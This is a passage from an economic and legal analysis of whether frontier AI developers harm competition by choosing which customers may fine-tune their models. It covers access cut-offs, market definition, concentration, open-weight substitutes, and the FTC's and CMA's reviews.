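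Anthropic's clause could cover the contract-review firm's tool, because Anthropic has sold its own tools for legal work since February 2026. Read literally, the clause comes close to the no-rivals condition, although it governs all use of Claude, not just customization. Anthropic evidently doesn't apply it to every competitor, since it has supplied Cursor for years while selling Claude Code. This discretion is itself a risk for customers, because they can't tell from the contract when Anthropic will decide that their products compete with its own.

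A ban on training rival models is easier to defend than a ban on rival applications. Someone who collects a model's answers in bulk can train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation, and so obtain much of what the developer spent heavily to create. An application company pays each time it sends the model a question, and showing the answer to its user doesn't give it a model of its own.

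Some cases fall between the two. Suppose the contract-review firm can't customize a frontier model, so it uses the frontier model's answers to train a small open-weight model that reviews contracts. The firm has no plans to sell a general-purpose model, but it will buy fewer answers from the developer. The developer could argue that the small model competes with its own. On that reading, the clause would also block one of the firm's ways around a refusal.

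### The cut-offs since June 2025

The best-known case is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool let users choose among models from several developers. In early May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. About a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would end most of the start-up's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had been willing to pay for full capacity, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Cuts Windsurf’s Claude Access Following OpenAI Acquisition Reports*. Users with their own Anthropic accounts could still connect Claude to the tool.

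Anthropic said that it was short of computing power and wanted to keep what it had for lasting partnerships. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan also said at a conference that week, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Ramzanali and Rajan suggest another possible motive, that Anthropic was by then selling Claude Code to the same programmers.

Later events make OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf the more likely reason. The sale fell through in July, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. By November Windsurf was offering Claude again, and its default model was based on Claude. Cognition's coding agent also competes with Claude Code, so a wish to weaken competing coding tools would not explain why Anthropic resumed supply. Anthropic may instead have resumed it because the shortage eased.

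In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used the model to test GPT-5 before its launch. According to Brookings, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. Companies in many industries test competitors' products, and comparing models is different from training on a competitor's output. Anthropic's decision is still easy to understand as one model developer declining to help another with its next release, and it had little to do with applications.

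In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, the developer of the Grok models, from using Claude through Cursor. Brookings reports that xAI had been using Cursor to help train and test its own model. Ramzanali and Rajan object that Anthropic was controlling its customer's customer. Anthropic's reasons are less well documented than in the Windsurf case, but its terms forbid using Claude to train a competing model. Cursor kept its access even though it competed with Claude Code more directly than xAI did, which suggests that Anthropic was protecting its models more than its coding tool.

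SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI earlier in 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken agreements before. As an example, it cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

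OpenAI may have had other reasons to stop supplying Cursor. It sells Codex, which competes with Cursor, and IDC (2026), a market research firm, expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex. Musk had also sued OpenAI and lost earlier that year, according to a report carried by Euronext. Cursor was no longer independent of OpenAI's competitors. It had released Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI business in July (The Next Web, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

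OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended the November deadline and on 2 December announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds its newest ones. OpenAI said the agreement contains stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their output (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). This outcome fits OpenAI's stated concern, since the tool still competes with Codex and the protections were apparently enough to settle the matter. It would also fit a threat made to get better terms. Even so, Cursor's customers spent three months not knowing whether they would keep OpenAI's models.

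All of these disputes were about using a model. The only hint of customization is Ramzanali and Rajan's remark that Windsurf had fine-tuned the Claude model it offered by default. They cite no source for it, and no primary source seems to confirm it. The only Claude model publicly offered for fine-tuning in 2025 was Claude 3 Haiku, but they describe the dispute as being over Sonnet models. If Windsurf did have a private arrangement, its case would be an example of a customer losing customization after a change in its relations with a competitor, but the available evidence supports only a loss of access.

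No refusal of customization has been documented, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. Users notice the same day when a popular tool loses a model, whereas only a few people may know when a developer rejects an application to a private program. The rejected firm also has good reason to keep quiet, because it probably still buys ordinary access from the same developer. And there is so little customization of frontier models that most firms have never had a chance to apply.

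### Stakes in customers

A developer can also have a reason to favour customers in which it has invested. The OpenAI Startup Fund holds a stake in Harvey, the legal software company for which OpenAI built a custom model. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that OpenAI therefore has an incentive to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups. They put the fund's planned investments at nearly $300 million and note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has personally invested in hundreds of companies.

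A developer's incentive to turn away a rival depends heavily on the size of its stake in the competing company. Suppose the developer in the invented example has no legal tool but owns 10 percent of a company that does, and that this company also earns 60 percent on each sale. The developer's share of the profit is then 6 cents for every dollar of sales the company wins from the rival. Even if all $30 million in sales moved to the company, the developer would gain $1.8 million and lose the $4 million it used to earn from the rival. A small stake is therefore a weak reason to turn away a paying customer, unless the developer expects the value of its shares to rise by much more than a year's profit.

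A developer has more reason to favour a company it partly owns when places are limited. If a program has room for one more legal company and two apply, the developer may lose nothing by picking the one it partly owns. Harvey's selection is consistent with such favouritism, but also with OpenAI's account that the public tools were too limited for Harvey. It would help to know whether a competing legal company asked for a similar model at the time and what answer it got.

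The same question arises for chip suppliers. Jing, a former FTC staff member, asks whether Nvidia has the incentive and ability to favour AI developers it has invested in when it allocates scarce chips, and reports no public evidence that it has done so. Investment doesn't guarantee favourable treatment. OpenAI's fund led an $8 million investment in Cursor's maker in October 2023, but less than three years later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying the tool.

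A developer's dependence on a customer can protect that customer better than shareholding does. Anthropic blocked xAI in January 2026, but by May it was renting the entire capacity of SpaceX's Colossus One data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Jing values the deal at $45 billion. When OpenAI gave notice to Cursor in August, Anthropic announced within hours that it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor, even though Cursor now belonged to the same company as xAI.

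IDC considers it plausible that Anthropic treated Cursor better than Windsurf because it needed SpaceX's computing power. In the invented example, the most the developer could gain by refusing the rival is $14 million a year, the $18 million from winning every customer minus the $4 million it gives up. If the rival could retaliate by withdrawing computing power worth more than that to the developer, refusing would never be profitable. Windsurf had nothing comparable to withhold, and the contract-review firm in the example has nothing comparable either.

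## Can excluded companies get the same thing elsewhere?

For narrow work such as contract review, an excluded company can probably get similar results by training an open-weight model. In September 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The company may still fall short of a rival that has customized the newest closed model, but nobody seems to have published a test of how far.

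### Where the market ends

To define a market, competition authorities imagine that one company controls every product in a proposed group and ask whether it would profit from a small but lasting price rise, usually 5 percent. If the rise would lose money because too many customers would leave, the group is too narrow. The authority then adds the products those customers would switch to and repeats the test. The 2023 US merger guidelines also allow an authority to test for worse terms instead of a higher price, which suits a dispute about access.

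The share of sales the imaginary company can lose before a price rise lowers its profit depends on its margin. Suppose it earns 40 cents on each dollar of sales. If it raises its price by 5 percent, it earns 45 cents on what it used to sell for a dollar, so it can lose up to 11.1 percent of its sales (1 − 40/45) before its profit falls.

The price in this test has to cover running the customized model as well as training it. Training on the contract-review firm's 300 clauses would have cost $22.50 at OpenAI's 2024 price, and no firm changes supplier over another $1.13. In the table, the losses are invented:

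| Proposed market | Where customers would go | Sales lost | Does a 5% rise pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customizing one developer's model | Another developer's model | 30% | No |
| Customizing any frontier model | Open-weight models | 15% | No |
| Customizing any capable model, open-weight ones included | Prompting | 8% | Yes |
| All ways of adapting a model, prompting included | Ordinary software, or people | 4% | Yes |

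On these numbers, the narrowest market is customization of any capable model. If only 10 percent of sales would move to open-weight models, customized frontier models would be a separate market. A difference of a few percentage points therefore determines whether the frontier developers compete with every open-weight model or only with one another.

For a firm that has yet to choose a supplier, customization of one developer's model is probably too narrow to count as a market. In a survey of 100 of the world's largest companies, 81 percent were using or testing at least three model families (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). A firm that has already customized a model is less free to switch. In a 1992 case about Kodak copiers, the US Supreme Court accepted that parts and service for a single brand could form a market, because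 owners had already paid for the machines. A customer that loses customization after becoming the developer's rival could make a similar argument.

An excluded firm has little choice among frontier developers. Google sells tuning of recent Flash models to anyone, but OpenAI is withdrawing from self-serve tuning, and the only Anthropic model open to public tuning is old and small. How broad the market is therefore depends mostly on how many customers would accept an open-weight model.

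Most companies already use prompting. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, a report for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, found that prompt design was the dominant way of adapting models, followed by retrieval, while fine-tuning was still niche. Falling demand was also OpenAI's reason for closing its service. But companies that never wanted to customize are poor evidence of whether prompting would satisfy those that do. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's next survey, the share of AI builders that do further training on models rose from 6 percent in 2025 to 10 percent in 2026. Further training takes more work than prompting, so most of those builders presumably found prompting worse for the job.

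The price test can mislead if the supplier already has market power. A company that has raised its price as far as it profitably can will lose customers to poor substitutes if it goes higher, which makes those substitutes look like close ones. Economists have criticized a 1956 US Supreme Court decision for this reason, because it placed cellophane in a broad market for flexible packaging.

The rapid fall in AI model prices adds a difficulty, because a supplier with market power can overcharge by cutting its price more slowly than competition would force it to. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, an analysis by the expense-management company Ramp of its customers' payments, put the average price of a million tokens at $0.68, down 41 percent from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026. Businesses were also moving to cheaper models, so the drop in the average overstates the cuts in any one model's price.

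A market can be narrower when a supplier negotiates with each customer individually. If every customer pays the same price, the ones who could easily switch protect the rest from price increases. A supplier that sets terms customer by customer can charge more to the firms with no alternative, or refuse only them. The US guidelines allow an authority to define a market around such a group. Applicants to a vetted tier may have to explain what they are building, which helps the developer work out which of them have no alternative.

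### Shares of spending

No one seems to have published market shares for customization. The closest figures cover all company spending on models through APIs. Tully and colleagues estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40 percent of this spending, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. They asked 495 US decision-makers how they divided their work among models, weighted the answers by each company's scale and checked the results against public financial information.

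Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with a hundred equal suppliers scores 100. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with shares of 40, 27 and 21 percent, contribute 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, and the remaining 12 percent could add at most 144. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

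Concentration has risen since. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) put Anthropic at 55 percent, OpenAI at 31 percent and Google at 9 percent. These three shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,067.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Wang and colleagues work for a16z, an investor in OpenAI. They put OpenAI at about 56 percent of large companies' spending in January 2026, twice the share Menlo had given it a month earlier. Each investor ranked the company it had invested in first. Their samples also differed, since a16z left out start-ups, including the coding companies that spend heavily on Claude. The finding of high concentration holds whichever company leads, because OpenAI's 56 percent alone would add 3,136 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index.

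Brookings applies Menlo's shares to the wrong total, as do Ramzanali and Rajan. Both use the $37 billion that companies spent on all generative AI in 2025, rather than the $12.5 billion spent on model APIs.

Suppliers rank differently depending on the product. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported an August survey of 162 companies in which 33 percent named OpenAI as their main platform for building agents, 24 percent named Google and 11 percent named Anthropic. Anthropic's share of a customization market would probably be even smaller, because it sells little customization. Google, with only 9 percent of API spending, could become the largest public seller of closed-model tuning once OpenAI has closed its tuning platform. A large share of ordinary model use is therefore weak evidence of power over customization.

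### Open-weight models as a substitute

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on an index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, were closed and the next four were open. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader and cost 60 percent as much. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate of open models' lag behind closed ones, 4.4 months, is close to the four months that the research group Epoch AI found. Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle, so it may have changed since September.

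Open-weight models' four-month lag matters less for customization than for ordinary use, because developers mostly let outsiders customize old models. GPT-5, which Microsoft lets invited customers fine-tune, came out in August 2025. If the lag was similar then, open-weight models caught up with GPT-5 around the end of that year, and a firm without an invitation can now start from a better model. The firm would be at a greater disadvantage if a rival, or the developer's own product team, could customize the newest flagship. But general test scores don't measure how much a model gains from further training, so a lower-scoring model could be the better base for a particular job.

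Estimates of how many companies use open-weight models vary enormously:

- Menlo Ventures put them at 19 percent of US companies' use in September 2026 but only 4 percent of spending.
- Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reported that their share of the tokens companies sent through a gateway run by Databricks, a data-software company, rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November. The index covers more than 10,000 organizations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026).
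- Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, gave a figure of 56 percent of tokens in August on the gateway of Vercel, a company that serves web developers.
- Ramp found that at most 6.4 percent of the businesses that spend money on AI used them.

Menlo's two figures are consistent. 观察者网 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, open-weight models with 19 percent of tokens would account for 4.2 percent of spending. The other differences come partly from who is in each sample and partly from whether tokens or businesses are counted, since a few heavy users can greatly change a token count.

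Most spending still goes to closed models, even though they cost more than five times as much, which suggests that many customers don't see open-weight models as close substitutes. The companies known to have switched saved far more than 5 percent. In June 2026 Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, changed its default model from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 and cut its costs by about 95 percent, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending. Neither case involved customization. Still, a price rise can be unprofitable even if only the customers closest to leaving switch. In the invented example, losing 11.1 percent of sales is enough to cancel the gain.

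A company can train an open-weight model without its own data centre. In December 2025 Microsoft was adding Qwen3 32B, Ministral 3B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3 70B to the service in which it tunes OpenAI's models, with the same interface and a charge per token, as AliciaFrame announced. These models are small, and it takes far more computing power to train one the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which Fortune (2026) described as unusually large for an open-weight model. Of the AI builders that trained models further in 2026, 91 percent relied on outside partners. An excluded firm will therefore usually still depend on a supplier, but if one refuses, another can download the same weights and offer the same service.

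Cursor took this route, building its own model on a Chinese open-weight one and using the company Fireworks to run the model during reinforcement learning. Yet it kept offering Claude and OpenAI's models, so its own model evidently didn't satisfy all of its users. Cursor also had far more money and training data than the contract-review firm would have.

### What tuning a smaller model achieves

Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, said in AliciaFrame's post that its smaller tuned models outperformed larger leading ones and responded much faster. CoStar, a property company, chose Ministral 3B for search on its site Homes.com because it was cheap and quick. Docusign more than halved its cost per document and doubled its speed by tuning the models behind its document system. The post appeared on a blog run by Microsoft, which sells the tuning, and it omits accuracy scores, a description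 of the tests and the names of the larger models. These accounts make it plausible that a small tuned model can replace a large one in high-volume work, but the contract-review firm can't learn from them how much accuracy to expect.

For a foreclosure claim, the more useful comparison is between a tuned open-weight model and a tuned frontier model. Suppose an untuned frontier model judges 88 percent of contract clauses correctly, a tuned open-weight model 92 percent and a tuned frontier model 95 percent. The excluded firm does four points better by tuning the open-weight model than by using the frontier model untuned. But a law firm reviewing 10,000 clauses would still have to catch 300 more mistakes with the excluded firm's tool than with a selected rival's. Many law firms would pay for the more accurate tool, although under EU law's indispensability condition, even a worse substitute may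 be enough to defeat a claim.

A good study would train both models on the same examples and test them on clauses neither had seen. Lawyers would mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A gap between 92 and 95 percent accuracy could easily be chance with 200 test clauses, but almost certainly not with 2,000. The study should also report cost and speed, because a firm may prefer a model that makes slightly more mistakes at a fifth of the price.

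### What switching costs

Ramzanali and Rajan point out that a developer could use the licence terms on open weights to discriminate among customers. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. That affects a handful of very large companies but not the contract-review firm. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none disclosed its training data fully enough to count as open source. A firm can keep training weights it has downloaded, but without that data it could not rebuild the model if the developer stopped publishing new versions.

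Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, and some customers refuse to use them. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices in early 2025. Unlike using the app, running published weights on an American server doesn't require sending data to China, but a customer's security department may not accept the distinction. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

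Companies' resistance to Chinese models has weakened quickly. Tully and colleagues estimate that these models accounted for 1 percent of companies' API use in 2025. By September 2026, they accounted for 89 percent of US companies' spending on open-weight models, and Kimi alone accounted for 61 percent. Open-weight models made up only 4 percent of all model spending, so the Chinese share of the total was still below 4 percent. Because companies rely so heavily on one country for open-weight models, a future ban could remove most of the substitutes at once. A firm that sells to defence contractors may already have to plan as if a ban were in place and choose among smaller models from American and European developers.

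The work of moving to another model can cost more than the training. A customer keeps its examples and usually its grader, but an adapter works only with the model it was trained on. Suppose the contract-review firm pays $40,000 a year to run its tuned model. Moving would cost $16,000 for an engineer's time and $10,000 for lawyers to check the new model (50 hours at $200 an hour), or $26,000 in total. A 5 percent price rise would cost the firm $2,000 a year, so moving to avoid it would take 13 years to pay for itself. A new customer has no moving costs and can pick the cheaper supplier.

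Surveys suggest that changing supplier is uncommon but that many companies are prepared for it. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) reports that 11 percent of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same one. Some of those that stayed were no doubt satisfied. Wang and colleagues believe switching costs are rising, and found that many companies kept using older OpenAI models because these still worked well enough. A company that already runs three families of models can move ordinary work between them fairly easily, but it would still have to repeat any customization.

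Switching is easiest for a customer when the developer retires the base model it customized. The customer then has to train and check a new model whether it stays or leaves, so staying saves it little work. Many of OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers will be in this position in January 2027.

### Does a short lead matter?

The industry's leader has changed quickly, which is a serious argument against lasting market power. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of companies' spending fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent two years later, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. Google's share tripled over the same period and then fell by more than half in a year. *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (Axios, 2026) reports that in Ramp's data, which count paying businesses, Anthropic passed OpenAI only in April 2026, by 34.4 to 32.3 percent.

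Newcomers can also still grow. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that 6.3 percent of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceX's AI division in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month, and predicted that a three-way race would put more pressure on prices. The average price per million tokens fell another 21 percent that month. A few months earlier, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* had found no visible loss of customers to cheap Chinese models and no broad price cuts by the large American developers. By the time of *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced several price cuts.

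However, the lead has mostly passed among the same few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together had 69 percent of companies' spending in 2023, 88 percent in 2025 and 95 percent in 2026. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports Menlo partner Deedy Das's view that frontier models are extremely hard to build, which gives the leading developers a great advantage, but that no company's lead is permanent. The figures fit both points, so an application company can expect a different leader in a year or two, but still one of the same three companies.

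Ramzanali and Rajan argue that a series of short monopolies could harm application companies more than an ordinary monopoly does. Each leader would have market power for perhaps a few months after releasing a major model, and small advantages in that time could grow into lasting control. They add that one developer might keep the lead if models become better than people at improving themselves.

Their argument is strongest if each leader in turn excludes its rivals and the runner-up's model is much worse. Suppose three developers lead in turn for eight months each, and each refuses to let competing toolmakers customize its best model. The contract-review firm would be unable to customize the best model for two years, although no developer had led for longer than eight months. If the runner-up sold customization and its model was nearly as good, the firm would lose very little. The models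 that developers now publicly offer for customization lag well behind their flagships, so the firm's best alternative may be an open-weight model.

Where customers sign long contracts, the business a company wins during eight months of exclusive access can be closed to its competitors for years. But a programmer who picks a model from a menu can switch as soon as a better one appears.

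## What have the FTC and the CMA found?

Neither agency has determined whether selective customization harms competition. The CMA completed a broad review of AI models in April 2024, and the FTC published a staff study of three AI partnerships in January 2025. Both dealt mainly with computing power, investment deals and the products through which AI reaches users, but they also contain useful evidence about privileged access, most of it about what large cloud companies obtained for themselves.

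### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. According to public reports at the time, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. All three cloud companies also develop models, so each had invested in a competitor.

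Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions and hand over documents even when it has no specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC sent orders to the five companies in January 2024, and they supplied information until that September. FTC staff saw contracts and internal memos that outsiders had not, but the staff removed many names and figures before publication to protect trade secrets. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they used the word "market" in its everyday sense.

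The orders asked about "privileged access" to products or services between the partners. Some contracts gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment. Others required parity, meaning the developer had to treat the cloud company as well as it treated its other cloud partners or its own products. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, and could not use a substantially better model to attract customers to its own API. One cloud company said it had sought parity on timing, features, pricing and marketing.

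The contract-review firm would like a developer that sells its own legal tool to make a similar promise to provide the same model on the same day, with the same features. The cloud companies could negotiate for that promise because they were investing billions. Their parity clauses also don't guarantee access for their own customers. If a developer made tuning available on its partner's cloud on the first day, the cloud company could still invite 20 customers and turn away everyone else without breaking the agreement.

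The study shows that cloud partners could do things that ordinary customers could not, although it does not discuss customers' rights to fine-tune a model. Several partnerships gave cloud partners access to some of the developer's core technology, in some cases with the right to test it or sell products based on it. Staff quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Rights that broad probably include changing the weights, though the published text does not state this explicitly.

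At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Developers whose standard terms forbid customers from training on outputs may therefore let an investor do so in exchange for funding.

One cloud company wrote that its partnership would help it learn the "art" of "refining and reinforcing these types of models". Another document described an interest in having senior engineers work with the partner on tasks including fine-tuning. These documents support the idea that working closely with a developer teaches a company skills that outlast any one model. But the companies that gained were cloud companies, and the study does not show whether application companies in a vetted tier learn as much.

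### Inputs, switching costs and sensitive information

FTC staff listed three "areas to watch". The first was access to inputs, mainly computing power and skilled engineers. The staff suggested that a cloud company might limit computing power for developers other than its partner, but did not report that any company had done so.

Their evidence on shortages is more concrete. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power to train or fine-tune models but could not sign long contracts. An internal document also contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. These are some of the clearest signs in either agency's work that large customers can crowd out small ones. A shortage and a preference for long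 contracts were enough to shut out the start-ups without anyone vetting them.

The start-ups in that document wanted to rent chips, which is different from asking a developer for permission to tune a closed model. Staff also did not know whether the problem had continued. Microsoft's later discounts for training on spare capacity suggest it had eased, at least for small tuning jobs.

The second area was how hard it is for AI developers to change cloud providers. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years and at least $3 billion with Google, which was more than Google had invested in it at the time. Moving the software can also take a long time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

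Later events have weakened the worry that such deals would tie a developer to one cloud. Anthropic now works with all three large cloud companies, and with SpaceX. Customers with tuned models also face switching costs, but the FTC did not examine those costs.

The third area was sensitive information. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one also tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other developers' models, and used the figures in business decisions. Cloud companies can collect such data about any developer whose models they host, even if they have not invested in it.

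This makes the contract-review firm's fear of revealing its plans more reasonable, since it shows that a supplier can learn a great deal about its competitors and act on what it learns. It does not show that any supplier copied a customer's product. One company's document mentioned cloud partners "cloning" a developer's research, but only as a future risk.

An FTC blog post that accompanied the study left open how cloud companies share information among their AI, investment and cloud teams, and how they might steer customers toward their own models. The post also repeated a start-up's complaint, relayed by a journalist at an FTC event, that it had raised money for an idea and then found OpenAI pursuing the same one. The start-up was complaining about competition from a supplier and did not say that OpenAI had denied it anything.

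### What two commissioners objected to

Two of the five commissioners voted to publish the study but dissented from the part containing the areas to watch. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about those partnerships. He advised readers to skip that part or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He pointed out that staff themselves had excluded any analysis of the effects on competition from the study's scope.

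Ferguson described AI as possibly the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and wanted the FTC to make sure that those companies did not blunt that threat by controlling AI innovators. He also warned that hasty regulation could strangle the technology or drive it abroad.

Ferguson's criticism of the sample is fair. The FTC chose these partnerships because they were the largest, so we can learn little from them about ordinary dealings between a developer and its customers. But the contract terms are not speculative just because the sample is small. At least one developer owed its cloud partner parity, whatever other developers agreed to. Readers who followed Ferguson's advice to skip the disputed part would also miss evidence from an internal document about start-ups that could not get computing power.

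Holyoak and Ferguson joined each other's statements. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) valued the detail on how the partnerships worked but wanted to know more about their effect on speech. She suggested that the FTC might later examine whether agreements between these companies contain terms meant to reshape consumer products in ways that restrict free speech. As background, she mentioned AI companies' commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop or deploy AI. A developer that cites safety as the reason for attaching conditions to a vetted tier could therefore face questions in the US about speech as well as competition.

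Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after the study appeared. Because he considered the study's main warnings about AI partnerships premature, his appointment made a quick follow-up along the same lines less likely.

### The CMA's wider review

The CMA began its review of foundation models in May 2023. These are the large general-purpose models, open and closed, on which companies build applications. The CMA proposed a set of principles in September 2023, then published a short update paper on 11 April 2024 and a longer technical report five days later. The technical report, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), draws on public information and on conversations with developers, customers, academics and civil society groups. The FTC heard from a much narrower range of people but had the companies' own documents.

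In paragraph 5.3 the CMA set out three connected risks:

1. Firms that control critical inputs for developing models may restrict access to them to protect themselves from competition.
2. Powerful incumbents could use their positions in consumer or business markets to distort the choice of AI services and restrict competition in applications.
3. Partnerships between important companies could reinforce or extend market power.

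The CMA worried that incumbents Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple controlled both inputs such as computing power and the products through which most people would encounter AI, such as search engines and office software. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in its account mainly as companies that these incumbents supply, fund or distribute. The two companies now lead the sale of model access to businesses. If either refuses to let a rival customize a model, that raises some of the same issues, but the CMA was describing a different situation.

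The CMA also counted more than 90 partnerships since 2019 that linked the five incumbents and the chip designer Nvidia to AI developers, application companies and suppliers of data or tools. The number shows how closely connected the industry is, but it is a poor measure of harm because the CMA included any relationship that one of the companies publicly called a partnership or collaboration. A deal to list a model on a cloud marketplace counts as much as a multibillion-dollar investment. Most of the partnerships apparently did not involve buying half or more of the other company. The CMA acknowledged that partnerships can speed up innovation and said it had to judge each one on its own facts.

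It did name some features that would increase its concern, including highly capable models, a partner that already has power over a critical input or in the markets where companies use the models, and influence by one partner over the other's plans, especially when the two exchange information. OpenAI's stake in the legal software company Harvey involves highly capable models. Whether it has the other features depends on facts that are not public, such as how much influence the stake gives OpenAI.

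### Fine-tuning, self-preferencing and safety

The CMA mentioned fine-tuning several times but never treated access to it as a competition problem. In paragraph 2.44 it described the tuning services of OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Mosaic as potentially helpful to companies that want a customized model but lack the staff to build one. In paragraph 2.19 it reported one participant's view that models might need less fine-tuning in future, because customers could fit the relevant information into a longer prompt. Two years later, OpenAI gave a similar reason for closing its self-serve fine-tuning service.

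Paragraph 3.33 is more useful to an excluded firm. In it, the CMA observed that using a model through an API gives a company limited flexibility and makes it dependent on the supplier. It concluded that no one should unnecessarily limit the different ways to access a model. The contract-review firm could argue that tuning is one of these ways. A developer would reply that it has good reasons for its limits, and that the CMA objected only to unnecessary ones.

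The CMA said that the best products should win and that anti-competitive self-preferencing, tying or bundling should not hold them back (paragraphs 3.56 to 3.59 and 5.14). The word "anti-competitive" leaves room for a company to favour its own product when doing so does not harm competition. Most of the CMA's examples concern a company building its own AI into a popular product it already controls, as Microsoft does with Copilot in Office.

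The CMA came closest to addressing selective access in paragraph 5.13, where it warned that if some application companies get leading models on exclusive or advantageous terms, they could entrench their positions and hold back rivals. It added that the advantage could grow if the favoured company's product attracted more users and so generated more data for improving models. An invitation to tune GPT-5 when competitors cannot is an advantageous term in the ordinary sense. But the CMA gave no example of this happening, and it was most concerned where the favoured company was already powerful.

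The CMA does not seem to have considered a developer that withholds a model, or the right to tune it, on safety grounds. In paragraph 3.85 it reported one developer's argument that the makers of closed models can build in several layers of protection and monitor their use. With an open model, a malicious user can remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model for harmful purposes. This supports keeping the weights on the developer's own servers more strongly than it supports choosing among customers, because a developer that runs the tuning itself can monitor all of them.

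The CMA warned in paragraph 4.8 that government safety rules so burdensome that only large companies can comply would keep smaller ones out. In paragraph 4.9 it added that targeted and proportionate safety measures can help competition, since customers buy more readily when they trust a product. The same reasoning applies when a developer imposes its own review, since a small firm faces the same burden either way.

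### How a vetted tier measures up against the CMA's principles

The CMA confirmed six principles in April 2024 and urged companies to follow them, but they are guidance with no penalties of their own. The CMA did not apply them to customization, so the application that follows extends its reasoning and is not the CMA's own view.

**Access.** The CMA wanted companies to have ready access to what they need to develop models, without undue restriction. It had data, computing power, expertise and funding in mind, but paragraph 3.5 also mentions adapting models for particular uses. An invitation-only tier restricts access by design, so the question is whether the restriction is undue. Outsiders can't judge this for GPT-5 tuning because Microsoft has not disclosed its criteria. The restriction matters less if an open-weight model would serve an excluded firm nearly as well.

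The **diversity** principle calls for a lasting range of models, business models and ways of releasing them. A vetted tier can add to that range if developers would otherwise allow no customization, but it reduces the range if it replaces a service open to everyone, and more so if every leading developer does the same.

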